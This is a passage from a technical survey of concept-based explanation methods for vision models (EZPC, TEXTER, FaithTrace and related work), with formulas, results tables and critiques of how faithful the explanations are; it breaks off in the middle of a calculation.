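To make the picture's list, the method divides the image patches into two groups by the similarity of their features and keeps the group that contains the main object. It then clusters these patches into parts, such as a dog's snout or ears, across many pictures at once so that the parts correspond between pictures. CLIP encodes each part with a red circle drawn around it or with its surroundings blurred, and the method retrieves the best-matching phrases from the bank. Many parts would otherwise receive the same phrase, so the method uses optimal transport to spread the phrases among them.

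The class's list contains the phrases whose text vectors are closest to the vector of the predicted class name. It doesn't depend on the picture. A user who asks about another class keeps the picture's list and replaces only the class's list.

For a cello, the shared phrases included "strings stretched across the head" and "a sound hole". For a rattlesnake, the class's list contained suitable phrases, but only one was also in the picture's list. Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the text encoder represents rattlesnakes better than the image encoder does. Comparing the two lists shows where the match between picture and class is weak, which a single list would not show.

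But a phrase's presence in both lists doesn't measure how much it contributes to the score. A shared phrase counts the same whether it matches the class strongly or only just makes the list, and a phrase that narrowly misses either list isn't counted. The method's numbers describe models, and don't show which shared concept decided a particular prediction. Sammani and Deligiannis remove phrases from the picture's list one by one, starting with the most important, and measure how quickly this reduces the mutual information between the two lists, which is how much one list reveals about the other. The area under the resulting curve rises with accuracy among models of the same design, from 3.61 for ViT-B/32 to 4.47 for ViT-L/14. This supports the idea that the encoders of better models share more concepts.

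### EZPC: one set of concepts for picture and class

EZPC, introduced by Ozdemir and colleagues, replaces the overlap between lists with a product for every concept. It learns a matrix $A$ with one column $a_j$ per concept. Multiplying the image vector by $a_j$ gives the picture's activation for the concept, and multiplying the class vector by $a_j$ gives the class's activation. The concept's contribution is the product of the two, and the score is the sum over all $m$ concepts:

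$$e_j(x,c) = (v\cdot a_j)(u_c\cdot a_j), \qquad S_c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} e_j(x,c) = v^{\top} A A^{\top} u_c$$

The class vector enters every term, so to explain a margin the user simply replaces $u_c$ with $u_c-u_r$.

The obvious choice for $A$, the matrix of text vectors for the concept phrases (which Ozdemir and colleagues call $\Phi$), fails completely. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it gives 1.3% accuracy on the 80 classes used for training and 0% on the other 20. A classifier that gave every picture the same one of those 80 labels would score the same. This is probably because the phrase vectors, which have high average similarity, share a large component that outweighs the differences between pictures when thousands of products are added up.

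EZPC therefore starts from $A=\Phi$ and adjusts the matrix, while CLIP stays fixed. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{dm}\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij}-\Phi_{ij})^2}_{\text{matching}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{A}(x)\,\Vert\,P^{\text{CLIP}}(x)\big)}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The matching loss keeps each column of the matrix close to the CLIP vector of its phrase, which has $d$ entries. The reconstruction loss compares EZPC's class probabilities with CLIP's over a batch of $B$ pictures, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Neither loss needs labelled pictures. After training, EZPC can explain classes outside the training set, because their activations require only a text vector and the matrix.

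EZPC generalizes fairly well across datasets. Ozdemir and colleagues trained it on ImageNet-100 and then added the 200 bird species of the CUB dataset to the list of classes. EZPC's combined score for the old and new classes was 0.515, compared with 0.526 for CLIP.

EZPC is also fast, because the matrix needs fitting only once. It took 5.90 milliseconds per picture, compared with 5.77 for CLIP alone. SpLiCE and Z-CBM, which solve a new regression for every picture, took 339 and 542 milliseconds. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured only about 55 milliseconds for Z-CBM, so part of the difference may come from the implementation.

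### Accuracy and readable concepts

In the main accuracy test, EZPC is trained on 80% of the classes and then chooses among all of them. The results below are harmonic means, $H = 2ab/(a+b)$, of the accuracy $a$ on the training classes and the accuracy $b$ on the remaining classes, so they are low if either accuracy is low. All the methods use CLIP RN50. The last column gives the percentage of pictures for which EZPC and CLIP choose the same class.

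| Pictures | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE | EZPC agrees with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 92.92% |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.481 | 0.462 | 0.300 | 72.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.365 | 0.270 | 80.26% |
| CUB birds | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.189 | 0.070 | 84.03% |
| Places365 scenes | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 0.282 | 79.92% |

EZPC scores close to CLIP except on ImageNet-1k, the full set of 1,000 classes, where it scores about five points lower. It beats Z-CBM by a wide margin on ImageNet-100 and bird images and by a small margin on ImageNet-1k, but Z-CBM is slightly ahead on scene images.

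The comparison with the other two methods needs some caution because Ozdemir and colleagues ran them with default settings, which their developers had chosen for other CLIP models. With ViT-B/32, Yamaguchi and colleagues found Z-CBM slightly more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet. SpLiCE also has a particular problem with specialised classes such as "red-breasted merganser", which one or two common words can't easily describe. Adding the class names to its vocabulary raises its accuracy considerably, but the explanation can then repeat the class name.

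In EZPC, $\lambda$ controls the balance between accuracy and readable concepts. On ImageNet-100, the harmonic mean rises from 0.358 at $\lambda=0.01$ to 0.630 at 0.1 and 0.682 at 1, then levels off around 0.69 from $\lambda=10$ upwards. In Ozdemir and colleagues' examples, the top concepts fit the image at $\lambda=1$, but unrelated concepts appear among them at $\lambda=100$. They set $\lambda$ to 1 for most datasets and to 5 for birds and scenes.

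When EZPC is trained with the reconstruction loss alone, its harmonic mean is 0.693, the same as CLIP's, even though nothing in training keeps the columns near their phrases. High accuracy therefore does not ensure that the words in the explanation are right. The evidence about readability is less systematic. It consists mainly of example pictures, which someone must judge in order to choose $\lambda$.

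### What "faithful by construction" covers

Ozdemir and colleagues describe EZPC's explanations as faithful "by construction" because the concept contributions add up to the score that decides the class. This is correct for EZPC's own score. If a concept contributes 0.03, removing its term from the sum lowers the score by exactly 0.03.

The claim extends to CLIP only where EZPC and CLIP choose the same class. On ImageNet-1k, they choose different classes for more than a quarter of the pictures, and for those, EZPC's explanation applies to its own choice, not CLIP's. Similar accuracy can hide this disagreement. In the bird results, the harmonic means differ by only 0.009, but the models disagree on 16% of the pictures. Ozdemir and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on large datasets to greater ambiguity between classes, not to a failure of the concepts. Even if that is the cause, the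 explanation still doesn't account for CLIP's choice when the models disagree.

They also report very small divergences between the two models' probabilities, such as 0.000006 on ImageNet-100. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their formula for the probabilities omits CLIP's factor of 100, which makes CLIP's probabilities nearly equal for all classes. Two models can then have almost identical probabilities and still rank different classes first.

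A deeper difficulty remains when the scores match perfectly. EZPC's score depends on the concepts only through $AA^{\top}$. If we multiply $A$ by any rotation matrix $R$, then

$$(AR)(AR)^{\top} = A R R^{\top} A^{\top} = AA^{\top}$$

and every score for every picture and class stays the same. The contributions of the individual concepts do not. Suppose there are two concepts, with activations of 0.6 and 0.2 for the picture and 0.5 and 0.1 for the class. Their contributions are 0.30 and 0.02, which add up to 0.32. Rotating both sets of activations by 45 degrees gives contributions of 0.24 and 0.08, which also add up to 0.32. Both splits are "faithful by construction" in the sense of adding up to the score, so this property can't tell us which is right.

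The matching loss determines which of these splits is chosen by tying each column to a phrase. Ozdemir and colleagues report that after training, the average cosine between a column and its own phrase vector is 0.65, and take this as evidence that the columns keep their meaning. But two different phrases in the same bank have an average cosine of 0.69, so on average a column is no closer to its own phrase than two different phrases are to each other. The columns may still have kept their meanings if training shifted them all in a similar way. A better test would check whether each column is closer to its own phrase than to any other. The retrieved pictures are more reassuring, since they show birds for the "large wings" column and architecture for the "large buildings" column.

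Even a column with the right meaning can name something that isn't in the picture. For a photograph that EZPC classified as "sea", the top concepts included "a beach" and "reefs", but also "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", neither of which was visible. Ozdemir and colleagues explain that these concepts reflect associations with the class. The product shows how this can happen:

| Concept | Picture's activation | Class's activation | Contribution |
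|---|---|---|---|
| a beach | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.048 |
| a hammock | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.039 |
| a grey sky | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.035 |

In these invented numbers, the grey sky matches the picture best, but the hammock ranks above it because it is more strongly associated with "sea". The picture's activation for "a hammock" is not zero, perhaps because CLIP learned from holiday photographs that show beaches and hammocks together. The hammock's contribution is part of EZPC's score, so the explanation is arithmetically faithful to that score, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that CLIP had detected a hammock. Showing the two activations beside their product makes this easier to notice, because a concept that ranks high mainly through its association with the class will have a high class activation and an unremarkable picture activation.

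## Retrieving phrases through a synthetic image of the class evidence

Ordinary image classifiers have no text encoder, so a method that explains their decisions in words must first link their features $z(x)$ to CLIP's space. Text-To-Concept makes this link for the features of the whole image. TEXTER uses the same link, but first replaces the original image with a synthetic image of the evidence for the target class.

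### Fitting the aligner

Moayeri and colleagues fit the aligner on $N$ ImageNet photographs, with CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder as the target, by minimising the average squared error:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big\lVert W z(x) + b - f_{\text{img}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

This is a separate linear regression for each number in CLIP's image vector, fitted without any text. Phrases can be compared with the classifier's features only because CLIP's training had already placed pictures near their descriptions. To encode a phrase, Moayeri and colleagues insert it into templates such as "a photo of {}" and average the text vectors. Text-To-Concept then ranks the phrases by their cosine similarity to $Wz(x)+b$.

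Moayeri and colleagues restrict the aligner to a linear map so that it changes the meaning of the features as little as possible. This limits the risk but doesn't remove it, because a regression uses any correlation in the training pictures. Suppose a classifier's features encode a bird's species but not the seeds on the ground, and 60% of the training pictures of that species show seeds. The best prediction of CLIP's vector then includes about 60% of the "seeds" component for every picture of the species, even those without seeds. "Birdseed" could therefore rank high even though seeds have no effect on the classifier's output.

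In published tests, the aligner works reasonably well on average. Across many pairs of models, linear alignment explained more than 60% of the variation in the second model's vectors. Moayeri and colleagues also tested phrases for 28 visual attributes on the labelled RIVAL10 dataset, using a ResNet-50. A picture with a given attribute scored higher than a picture without it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful but far from reliable for a single phrase and a single picture. Performance was much worse on content that is of little use for classifying ImageNet images. For example, most of the models barely beat chance at recognising digits.

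On the same dataset, a linear classifier that received only the 28 similarities identified the correct class in 93.8% of pictures, almost as many as one that received the true attribute labels (94.5%). Because the similarities are imperfect measures of the attributes, such high accuracy probably means that they also reflect the class itself. A phrase may therefore match a picture partly through its association with the class, as "distinctive ribbit sound" probably did for the bullfrog.

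### Mapping text into the classifier instead

Moayeri and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, moving CLIP's text vectors into the classifier's feature space. They found this less effective, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than the features of most classifiers. Sammani and Deligiannis do this step without CLIP's space, by training a small network to turn the text "an image of a {class}" into the classifier's own weight vector for that class. They train it on only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which takes about 10 seconds. The text encoder is MPNet, which was trained on text alone (Yamauchi and colleagues describe the encoder as CLIP's). The network can then turn any phrase into a vector that is comparable with $z(x)$. To write an explanation, the method repeatedly adjusts the input to a language model, GPT-2, so that its sentence moves closer to the image's features.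 This takes about 35 seconds.

A thousand examples is a small training set for such a mapping. When Sammani and Deligiannis trained it on 900 classes and tested it on pictures from the other 100, a ResNet-50 chose the right class out of all 1,000 for 33% of the pictures, and one vision transformer did so for only 9%. The sentences also describe the whole picture, as Text-To-Concept's phrases do. For a photograph classified as "pill bottle", jars in the background led to a sentence about caffeine and garlic powder. The method still uses CLIP at the end, to select the generated sentence that best matches the photograph from several candidates.

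### TEXTER's procedure

Yamauchi and colleagues published TEXTER in the Findings track of CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. TEXTER uses the same aligner as Text-To-Concept but gives it a different image. The procedure has five steps.

**Rewriting the features.** A single number in a feature vector often responds to several unrelated things. TEXTER therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a combination of units from a much larger set, with most of them at zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from those units:

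$$a(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(z(x) - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat z(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x)$$

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $z(x)$ and $\hat z(x)$, in the hope that each unit will represent one recognisable pattern. Yamauchi and colleagues use eight times as many units as features and keep 10% of them active. A ResNet-50 with 2,048 features therefore needs 16,384 units, with about 1,640 active for any image.

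**Scoring the units.** TEXTER then measures how much each unit contributed to the target class with integrated gradients. This method raises all the units together from zero to their actual values in $M=100$ small steps. At each step it takes the gradient of the class score $F_c$, and it multiplies the average gradient by the unit's activation:

$$s_j^{(c)} = a_j(x)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial F_c\big(\tfrac{m}{M}a(x)\big)}{\partial a_j}$$

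If the classifier's last layer is linear, as it usually is, the gradient is the same at every step and the formula becomes much simpler:

$$s_j^{(c)} = a_j(x)\,(w_c\cdot d_j)$$

where $w_c$ is the class's weight vector in the last layer and $d_j$ is the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that belongs to unit $j$. The contributions of all the units then add up exactly to the class score of the rebuilt features, apart from the constant that the last layer adds for each class.

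In this invented example for the cat on the sofa, the units have names only to make the table readable.

| Unit | Activation | Effect on "cat" | Contribution to "cat" | Effect on "sofa" | Contribution to "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cushion pattern | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| whisker pattern | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| fur pattern | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The cushion unit is the most active, which is why whole-image matching returns "cushions". If TEXTER selected two units, it would choose whiskers and fur for "cat", and cushions and fur for "sofa". In the experiments, it selects the six units with the highest contributions, a set we call $U_c$.

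**Drawing the concept image.** Feature visualisation starts from an arbitrary picture and changes it step by step to excite chosen units. TEXTER looks for the picture that maximises the sum of the six activations, with a penalty $R$ that discourages unnatural pictures:

$$\tilde x_c = \arg\max_{x'}\;\sum_{j\in U_c} a_j(x') - \lambda R(x')$$

Without strong restrictions, this kind of search tends to produce noise that activates the units but shows nothing recognizable. TEXTER uses MACO, a technique that treats the image as a sum of wave patterns. MACO fixes the strength of each wave and changes only its position, which keeps the result closer to a natural photograph. The search runs for 512 steps.

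MACO often repeats the same pattern across the synthetic image, so TEXTER takes six random crops from near the centre, each with sides 25% to 30% as long as the image's, and enlarges them to full size. The classifier encodes each crop, and the aligner maps the result into CLIP's space.

**Ranking the phrases.** The value of a phrase $q$ is its average similarity to the six crops $\tilde x_{c,1},\dots,\tilde x_{c,6}$:

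$$r_c(x,q) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\cos\big(W z(\tilde x_{c,k}) + b,\; f_{\text{text}}(q)\big)$$

The phrases come from the bank of 130 candidates described earlier, and the explanation is usually the top three. Unlike the formula for whole-image matching, this formula depends on the target class, because the class determines which units the concept image activates.

### Checking the concept image

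The phrases can only be as good as the concept image, so Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether the classifier predicts the same class for the concept image as for the photograph. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 200 classes, and made concept images both with and without the sparse autoencoder. The confidence ratio is the probability of the predicted class for the concept image divided by its probability for the photograph.

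| Classifier | Same class, without autoencoder | Same class, with autoencoder | Confidence ratio, without | Confidence ratio, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.38 | 1.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| ViT | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

The autoencoder is essential for the two transformers but harmful for the three convolutional networks. Yamauchi and colleagues describe the decreases as small, but for DINO ResNet-50, the share of concept images that the classifier assigns to the target class drops from 0.79 to 0.48, which is less than half. For a convolutional network, TEXTER without the autoencoder is the better first choice.

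Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the transformers' failure without the autoencoder to entangled features, which each mix several patterns. The failure may also have a simpler cause. A transformer's final features can be negative, and a negative feature with a negative weight counts as evidence for the class. If TEXTER selects such a feature, the concept image raises its value, which lowers the class score. This can't happen with an ordinary ResNet, whose final features are never negative. The autoencoder would also mostly avoid the problem, since the largest 10% of its values are likely to be positive. Reversing the sign of such features before generating the image would show how much of the failure this explains.

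Passing the check is necessary for a good explanation but only weak evidence of one. TEXTER chooses units because they raise the score for "cat" and then draws a picture that strongly activates them, so the classifier should label the result "cat". A picture drawn without a photograph, to maximise the "cat" score directly, would probably pass too. The confidence ratios above 1 show that many concept images are more typical of the class than the photographs they are meant to explain.

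A third measure is the cosine similarity between the photograph's scores and the concept image's scores across all classes. For ViT with the autoencoder, it is only 0.44, although 99% of the concept images keep the photograph's top class. The scores for the other classes therefore differ considerably. A stricter test would compare each concept image with its own photograph and with other photographs of the same class. If it resembled them all equally, it would represent the class rather than the classifier's decision about that photograph.

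### How much of the photograph remains

The photograph affects the concept image only through the choice of six units. Once TEXTER has chosen them, it discards their activations, and the optimisation gives all six the same weight. Two photographs with the same six units therefore have the same optimisation target, even if one shows a cat's face and the other mainly its back. Any difference between their explanations comes from the 30 picture-specific phrases in each bank or from the random crops.

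Equal weights can also distort the evidence. Suppose the six contributions to "cat" are 3.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The first unit provides most of the support, but the concept image can show any of the other five just as prominently. It would be easy to change the optimisation target to weight the activations by their contributions. The six may also account for only a small part of the score, because about 1,640 units are active in a ResNet-50. A user can check this by comparing the sum of the six contributions with the total.

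Even when a unit is well chosen, the concept image may not show what the unit responded to in the photograph. Feature visualisation produces an image of what activates the unit most strongly, but something else in the photograph may have activated it. For example, when a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER returned "slender antennae", although the likely cause was twigs in the background. The phrase misdescribes the photograph, but it is still informative if the reader understands it as "something the classifier treats like antennae".

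TEXTER also finds six units for any class, even one with no evidence in the picture. If a user asks about "submarine" for the cat photograph, some units will still rank highest, even if their contributions are close to zero. The optimisation then excites those units as strongly as it can and may produce a convincing metal hull. The classifier may well label this image "submarine", so the explanation could pass the validity check. The user could detect the problem by checking the six units' contributions before the optimisation, which removes the difference between weak and strong evidence. Comparing the contributions with typical values for real pictures of submarines would help the user judge how weak they are.

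The design allows explanations to differ between classifiers, as they did for the Bedlington terrier. For a goldfish photograph, TEXTER returned phrases about colour, such as "bright orange coloration", for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and "glass aquarium" for DINO ViT-S/8. Yamauchi and colleagues interpret such examples as a sign that transformers use context more. This interpretation would be more convincing if the procedure were repeated with new crops and a new starting picture, and the phrases varied less between runs than between classifiers.

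### From the concept image to the words

The last two steps of TEXTER are the same as in Text-To-Concept and have the same weakness. TEXTER uses the class score to choose which units go into the concept image, but it chooses the phrase by CLIP similarity alone. If the concept image for a bird shows striking orange feathers and a few branches, "perched on branch" could match it better than "orange plumage", even if the branches add nothing to the class score.

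Yamauchi and colleagues make this criticism themselves in their later paper on FaithTrace. They note that a concept image may contain elements that didn't directly contribute to the decision, and that a phrase's similarity to the image doesn't measure the phrase's effect on the decision. For a photograph of a magpie, TEXTER and Text-To-Concept both returned the phrase "foraging behavior", but moving the classifier's features slightly towards that phrase lowered the "magpie" score.

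In the same measurement on 1,000 pictures, TEXTER did better than Text-To-Concept on ResNet-50, ResNet-18, DINO ResNet-50 and ViT, but worse on DINO ViT-S/8. For ResNet-50, moving towards TEXTER's top phrase lowered the class score in 25% of the pictures, compared with 39% for Text-To-Concept. For DINO ViT-S/8, the figures were 62.5% and 48.7%, even though 89% of that model's concept images passed the validity check. On DINO ResNet-50, only 48% passed, yet TEXTER's top phrase lowered the score in 30% of the pictures. A concept image that the classifier recognises evidently doesn't guarantee a phrase that supports the class. The measurement isn't neutral, since FaithTrace selects phrases by the same quantity, but it doesn't obviously favour either TEXTER or Text-To-Concept.

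The aligner learned from photographs, but TEXTER applies it to synthetic pictures, which may cause errors. A linear map that is accurate on ordinary photographs can be very inaccurate for features outside their range, and the concept image pushes six units towards extreme values. The validity check can't detect this, because it uses neither the aligner nor CLIP. A user can test for it by passing the crops through CLIP's own image encoder and ranking the phrases again. If the two rankings differ greatly, the phrases are doubtful, because either the aligner has failed on the synthetic picture or CLIP doesn't recognise in it what the classifier does.

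### Cost and dependence on the training data

Text-To-Concept runs the classifier once per picture, then compares the result with every phrase. TEXTER needs 512 optimisation steps for each pair of picture and target class, and each step runs the classifier forwards and backwards. Explaining 1,000 pictures for one class each therefore takes about half a million steps. The bank also adds about 13 requests to generative models per explanation, at roughly ten phrases per request. Yamauchi and colleagues say they do not claim efficiency. Reusing one concept image for photographs that share a target class and the same six units could save time.

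The aligner and the autoencoder also need training, though only once per classifier. Yamauchi and colleagues fit the aligner on about 250,000 pictures, 20% of ImageNet's training set, and train the autoencoder for ten passes through the classifier's training data. A user who has the classifier but not its training pictures must use other pictures, and the explanations may be worse if these differ much from the originals.

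The same problem arises when the classifier is applied to new kinds of pictures. ImageNet contains few retinal scans, so an aligner fitted on it has little data for matching the classifier's features to the terms an eye specialist would use. Yamauchi and colleagues recommend the validity check as a warning of such mismatches. The check can reveal a poor autoencoder, but detecting a poor aligner requires a separate test, such as measuring how closely $Wz(x)+b$ matches CLIP's vector for new photographs from the same source.

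## Ranking phrases by their effect on the class score

FaithTrace, which Yamauchi and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the class score to choose the phrases, whereas TEXTER uses it only to build a concept image. For each candidate phrase, FaithTrace calculates how fast the class score would rise if the classifier's features moved towards that phrase.

### From a phrase to a direction

A phrase is a vector in CLIP's space, but the class score depends on the classifier's features $z$. FaithTrace therefore has to turn the phrase into a direction among those features, and it uses the same linear aligner as Text-To-Concept and TEXTER to do so. Let $t$ be the phrase's text vector and $h$ the aligned image vector, both scaled to length 1:

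$$h = \frac{Wz+b}{\lVert Wz+b\rVert}, \qquad r = h\cdot t$$

Text-To-Concept ranks phrases by the similarity $r$. FaithTrace instead takes the gradient of $r$ with respect to the features, the direction that raises the similarity fastest:

$$\nabla_z r = \frac{1}{\lVert Wz+b\rVert}\,W^{\top}(t - r\,h)$$

The bracket corrects for the image vector's length, as in the exact gradient of CLIP's class score. The matrix $W^{\top}$ then carries the result from CLIP's space into the classifier's. FaithTrace scales the gradient to length 1 and multiplies it by the gradient of the class score $F_c$, which gives the influence score:

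$$I_c(t) = \nabla_z F_c\cdot d_t, \qquad d_t = \frac{\nabla_z r}{\lVert \nabla_z r\rVert}$$

FaithTrace scores phrases from the same kind of bank that TEXTER uses and returns those with the highest positive scores. It does not optimise a concept image, so scoring each phrase takes only a few matrix operations.

In the examples, FaithTrace's phrases are often more specific than those of the earlier methods. It returned "orange mottled plumage" for the brambling, which Text-To-Concept and TEXTER had explained with birdseed and feeding. For a ring-necked snake, it returned "yellow contrast", which describes the ring around the neck, while Text-To-Concept's explanation focused on a human hand in the picture.

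Yamauchi and colleagues justify scaling each gradient to length 1 by saying that its length only rescales the score. This is true for a single phrase, but the lengths differ between phrases, so scaling can change the ranking. Suppose that without scaling, "orange plumage" scores 0.08 with a gradient of length 0.4, and "birdsong" scores 0.06 with a gradient of length 0.2. After scaling, the scores are 0.20 and 0.30, so "birdsong" ranks first. A short gradient means that changing the classifier's features has little effect on the phrase's similarity, so scaling favors phrases that the features express poorly.

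The derivative comes from an older method, TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find the direction for "striped", TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the features of striped pictures from those of random pictures, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. Since any set of pictures produces some direction, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and keep a concept only if its results are consistent. FaithTrace has no comparable check on individual phrases.

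### Checking what a direction means

The method assumes that a step along $d_t$ really adds the feature that the phrase names. To test this, Yamauchi and colleagues moved a picture's features 100 units along the direction and used MACO, the technique behind TEXTER's concept images, to find a picture $x'$ whose features match the result:

$$\min_{x'}\;\big\lVert z(x') - (z + 100\,d_t)\big\rVert^2$$

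For "sandy-colored plumage" and "vibrant blue plumage", the new pictures showed those colours and feather-like structures. For "perched on rock", they showed rock-like textures.

These pictures suggest that the directions are meaningful, but they are a few chosen examples without a control. The target includes the original features $z$, so some of the feathers and rocks may come from the photograph. Drawing the picture for $z$ alone, and for $z$ plus a step towards an unrelated phrase, would show what the direction adds. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem when they visualised TCAV directions by starting from a random image and maximising only the concept's direction. Their pictures for "knitted texture" and for two dog breeds were recognisable.

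Even a direction that produces the right picture can give a misleading influence score. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) distinguish the direction that best detects a concept from the direction in which the concept's presence moves the features. The two differ when other things affect the same features. For example, suppose feature 1 responds to orange plumage and to warm light, while feature 2 responds only to warm light. The best detector of orange plumage is feature 1 minus feature 2, so its direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. But adding orange plumage changes only feature 1, so it moves the features along $(1,0)$. If the class score ignores feature 1 and has a weight of −1 on feature 2, a step along the detector's direction raises the score at a rate of 0.71, although adding orange plumage does not change it.

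FaithTrace's direction is the gradient of a similarity, so it is a detector's direction. One could instead subtract the average features of pictures without the concept from the average features of pictures with it. Pahde and colleagues tested this difference on three datasets where they controlled the concept, and it matched the true direction better than a detector's weights did at every convolutional layer of a VGG16 network. To use it for FaithTrace, one could sort pictures by their similarity to the phrase and compare the average features of the top pictures with those of the rest. This wouldn't separate concepts that usually occur together, a problem *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls entanglement.

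### Presence, sensitivity and contribution

In an explanation of "cat", the phrase "whiskers" could mean that the picture shows whiskers (presence), that more of them would raise the "cat" score (sensitivity), or that they supplied part of the score for this picture (contribution). An invented example shows how these differ, using a linear score so that contribution is presence times sensitivity.

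| Phrase | Presence | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| cushions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| whiskers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| visible claws | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |

The top-ranked phrase is different in each column. Whole-image matching measures a phrase's presence in the picture and ranks "cushions" first. The influence score measures how sensitive the class score is to a phrase and ranks "visible claws" first, though this picture doesn't show any. EZPC multiplies the picture's activation by the class's activation, which comes closest to measuring how much a phrase contributes to the class score.

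The distinction is familiar from work on attribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates it with two investments that return 1.05 and 10 for each unit invested. The second is the better choice for new money. But if someone has already put 100 units into the first and 5 into the second, the first has returned 105 and the second only 50.

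A feature can also contribute to the class score even when the score is not sensitive to small changes in it. In an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows, then levels off. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire output. This can happen in a classifier if the evidence for a feature passes through a layer that saturates.

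Measuring a contribution also requires a reference point. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that multiplying an input by its gradient gives its contribution relative to an input of zero, so inputs near zero are assigned small contributions. Zero is a poor reference for a phrase, because CLIP gives even unrelated phrases some similarity to the picture. The phrase's average similarity over many pictures is a more sensible reference.

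For a photograph classified as "goldfish", FaithTrace returned "glass aquarium", and Yamauchi and colleagues describe the aquarium in the background as the actual driver of the prediction. The explanation is valuable because it identifies something other than the fish. The aquarium is present, and the influence score shows that the classifier is sensitive to the phrase's direction, but neither fact shows how much of the "goldfish" score came from the aquarium. The fish's colour and shape could have supplied most of it. A more direct test would be to replace the aquarium with another background and measure the drop in the score.

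In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) compare sensitivity with the effect of this kind of removal. They covered each concept in pictures that contained it and recorded how far the class probability fell. Across three classifiers, the rank correlation between TCAV's scores and these drops was only 0.19 to 0.32 on photographs of faces and 0.03 to 0.12 on everyday scenes. Their own method, which also hides the concept, reached 0.42 to 0.62 on faces and 0.26 to 0.34 on scenes. The test partly favors their method, since they created the reference values in much the same way. TCAV's low correlations are more informative, although errors in its concept directions and the black patches used for covering may also have lowered them. At the least, high sensitivity is weak evidence that removing the feature would change the prediction much.

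### How the picture enters the score

The influence score depends on the picture less than one might expect. If the classifier's last layer is linear, the gradient of the class score is the class's weight vector $w_c$, which is the same for every picture. Writing $k_c = W w_c$ for this vector carried into CLIP's space, we get

$$I_c(t) = \frac{k_c\cdot t \;-\; r\,(k_c\cdot h)}{\lVert W^{\top}(t - r\,h)\rVert}$$

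The first term in the numerator depends only on the phrase and the class. The picture affects the denominator and the second term, which is subtracted. If the aligned image points towards the class, so that $k_c\cdot h$ is positive, a better match between phrase and picture lowers the numerator. The picture may therefore be most useful in the concept bank, where it determines the 30 picture-specific candidates.

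*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024), an earlier method, trains a linear map from CLIP's space to the classifier's features and applies it to a phrase to get the phrase's direction. If the classifier's last layer is linear, the derivative of the class score along this direction is the same for every picture, so the ranking describes the class as a whole. For a ResNet-50, the top phrases for "bullfrog" included "green frog" and "boreal toad", and those for "albatross" included "gannet" and "seagull". These phrases, mostly names of similar classes, are reasonable as a description of sensitivity, since making a picture more like a gannet probably does raise the "albatross" score, but they don't describe evidence in any particular photograph.

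Such a ranking can still help find faults in a classifier. Nicolson and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier on data in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from medical reports for the class "collapsed lung". Support devices appeared in 44 of the top 50 sentences, compared with 13 for a classifier trained on the normal data. A class-level method is enough to reveal this kind of shortcut. FaithTrace's phrase "wetland habitat" for a jay mistaken for a heron may similarly reflect what the classifier learned about herons in general.

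### Applying the influence score to CLIP

Yamauchi and colleagues tested FaithTrace only on ordinary image classifiers, but the formula also works for CLIP as the classifier. It then needs no aligner. For the image vector $v$, the phrase vector $t$ and the class vector $u_c$, the gradients of the phrase's similarity and of the class score are, up to positive factors,

$$t - (v\cdot t)\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_c - (v\cdot u_c)\,v$$

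Scaling the first to length 1 means dividing it by $\sqrt{1-(v\cdot t)^2}$. Multiplying the two then gives

$$I_c(t) \;\propto\; \frac{t\cdot u_c - (v\cdot t)(v\cdot u_c)}{\sqrt{1-(v\cdot t)^2}}$$

The omitted factor, $100/\lVert f_{\text{img}}(x)\rVert$, is the same for every phrase. The following calculation uses invented similarities for the cat on the sofa, with $v\cdot u_c = 0.30$ for "cat".

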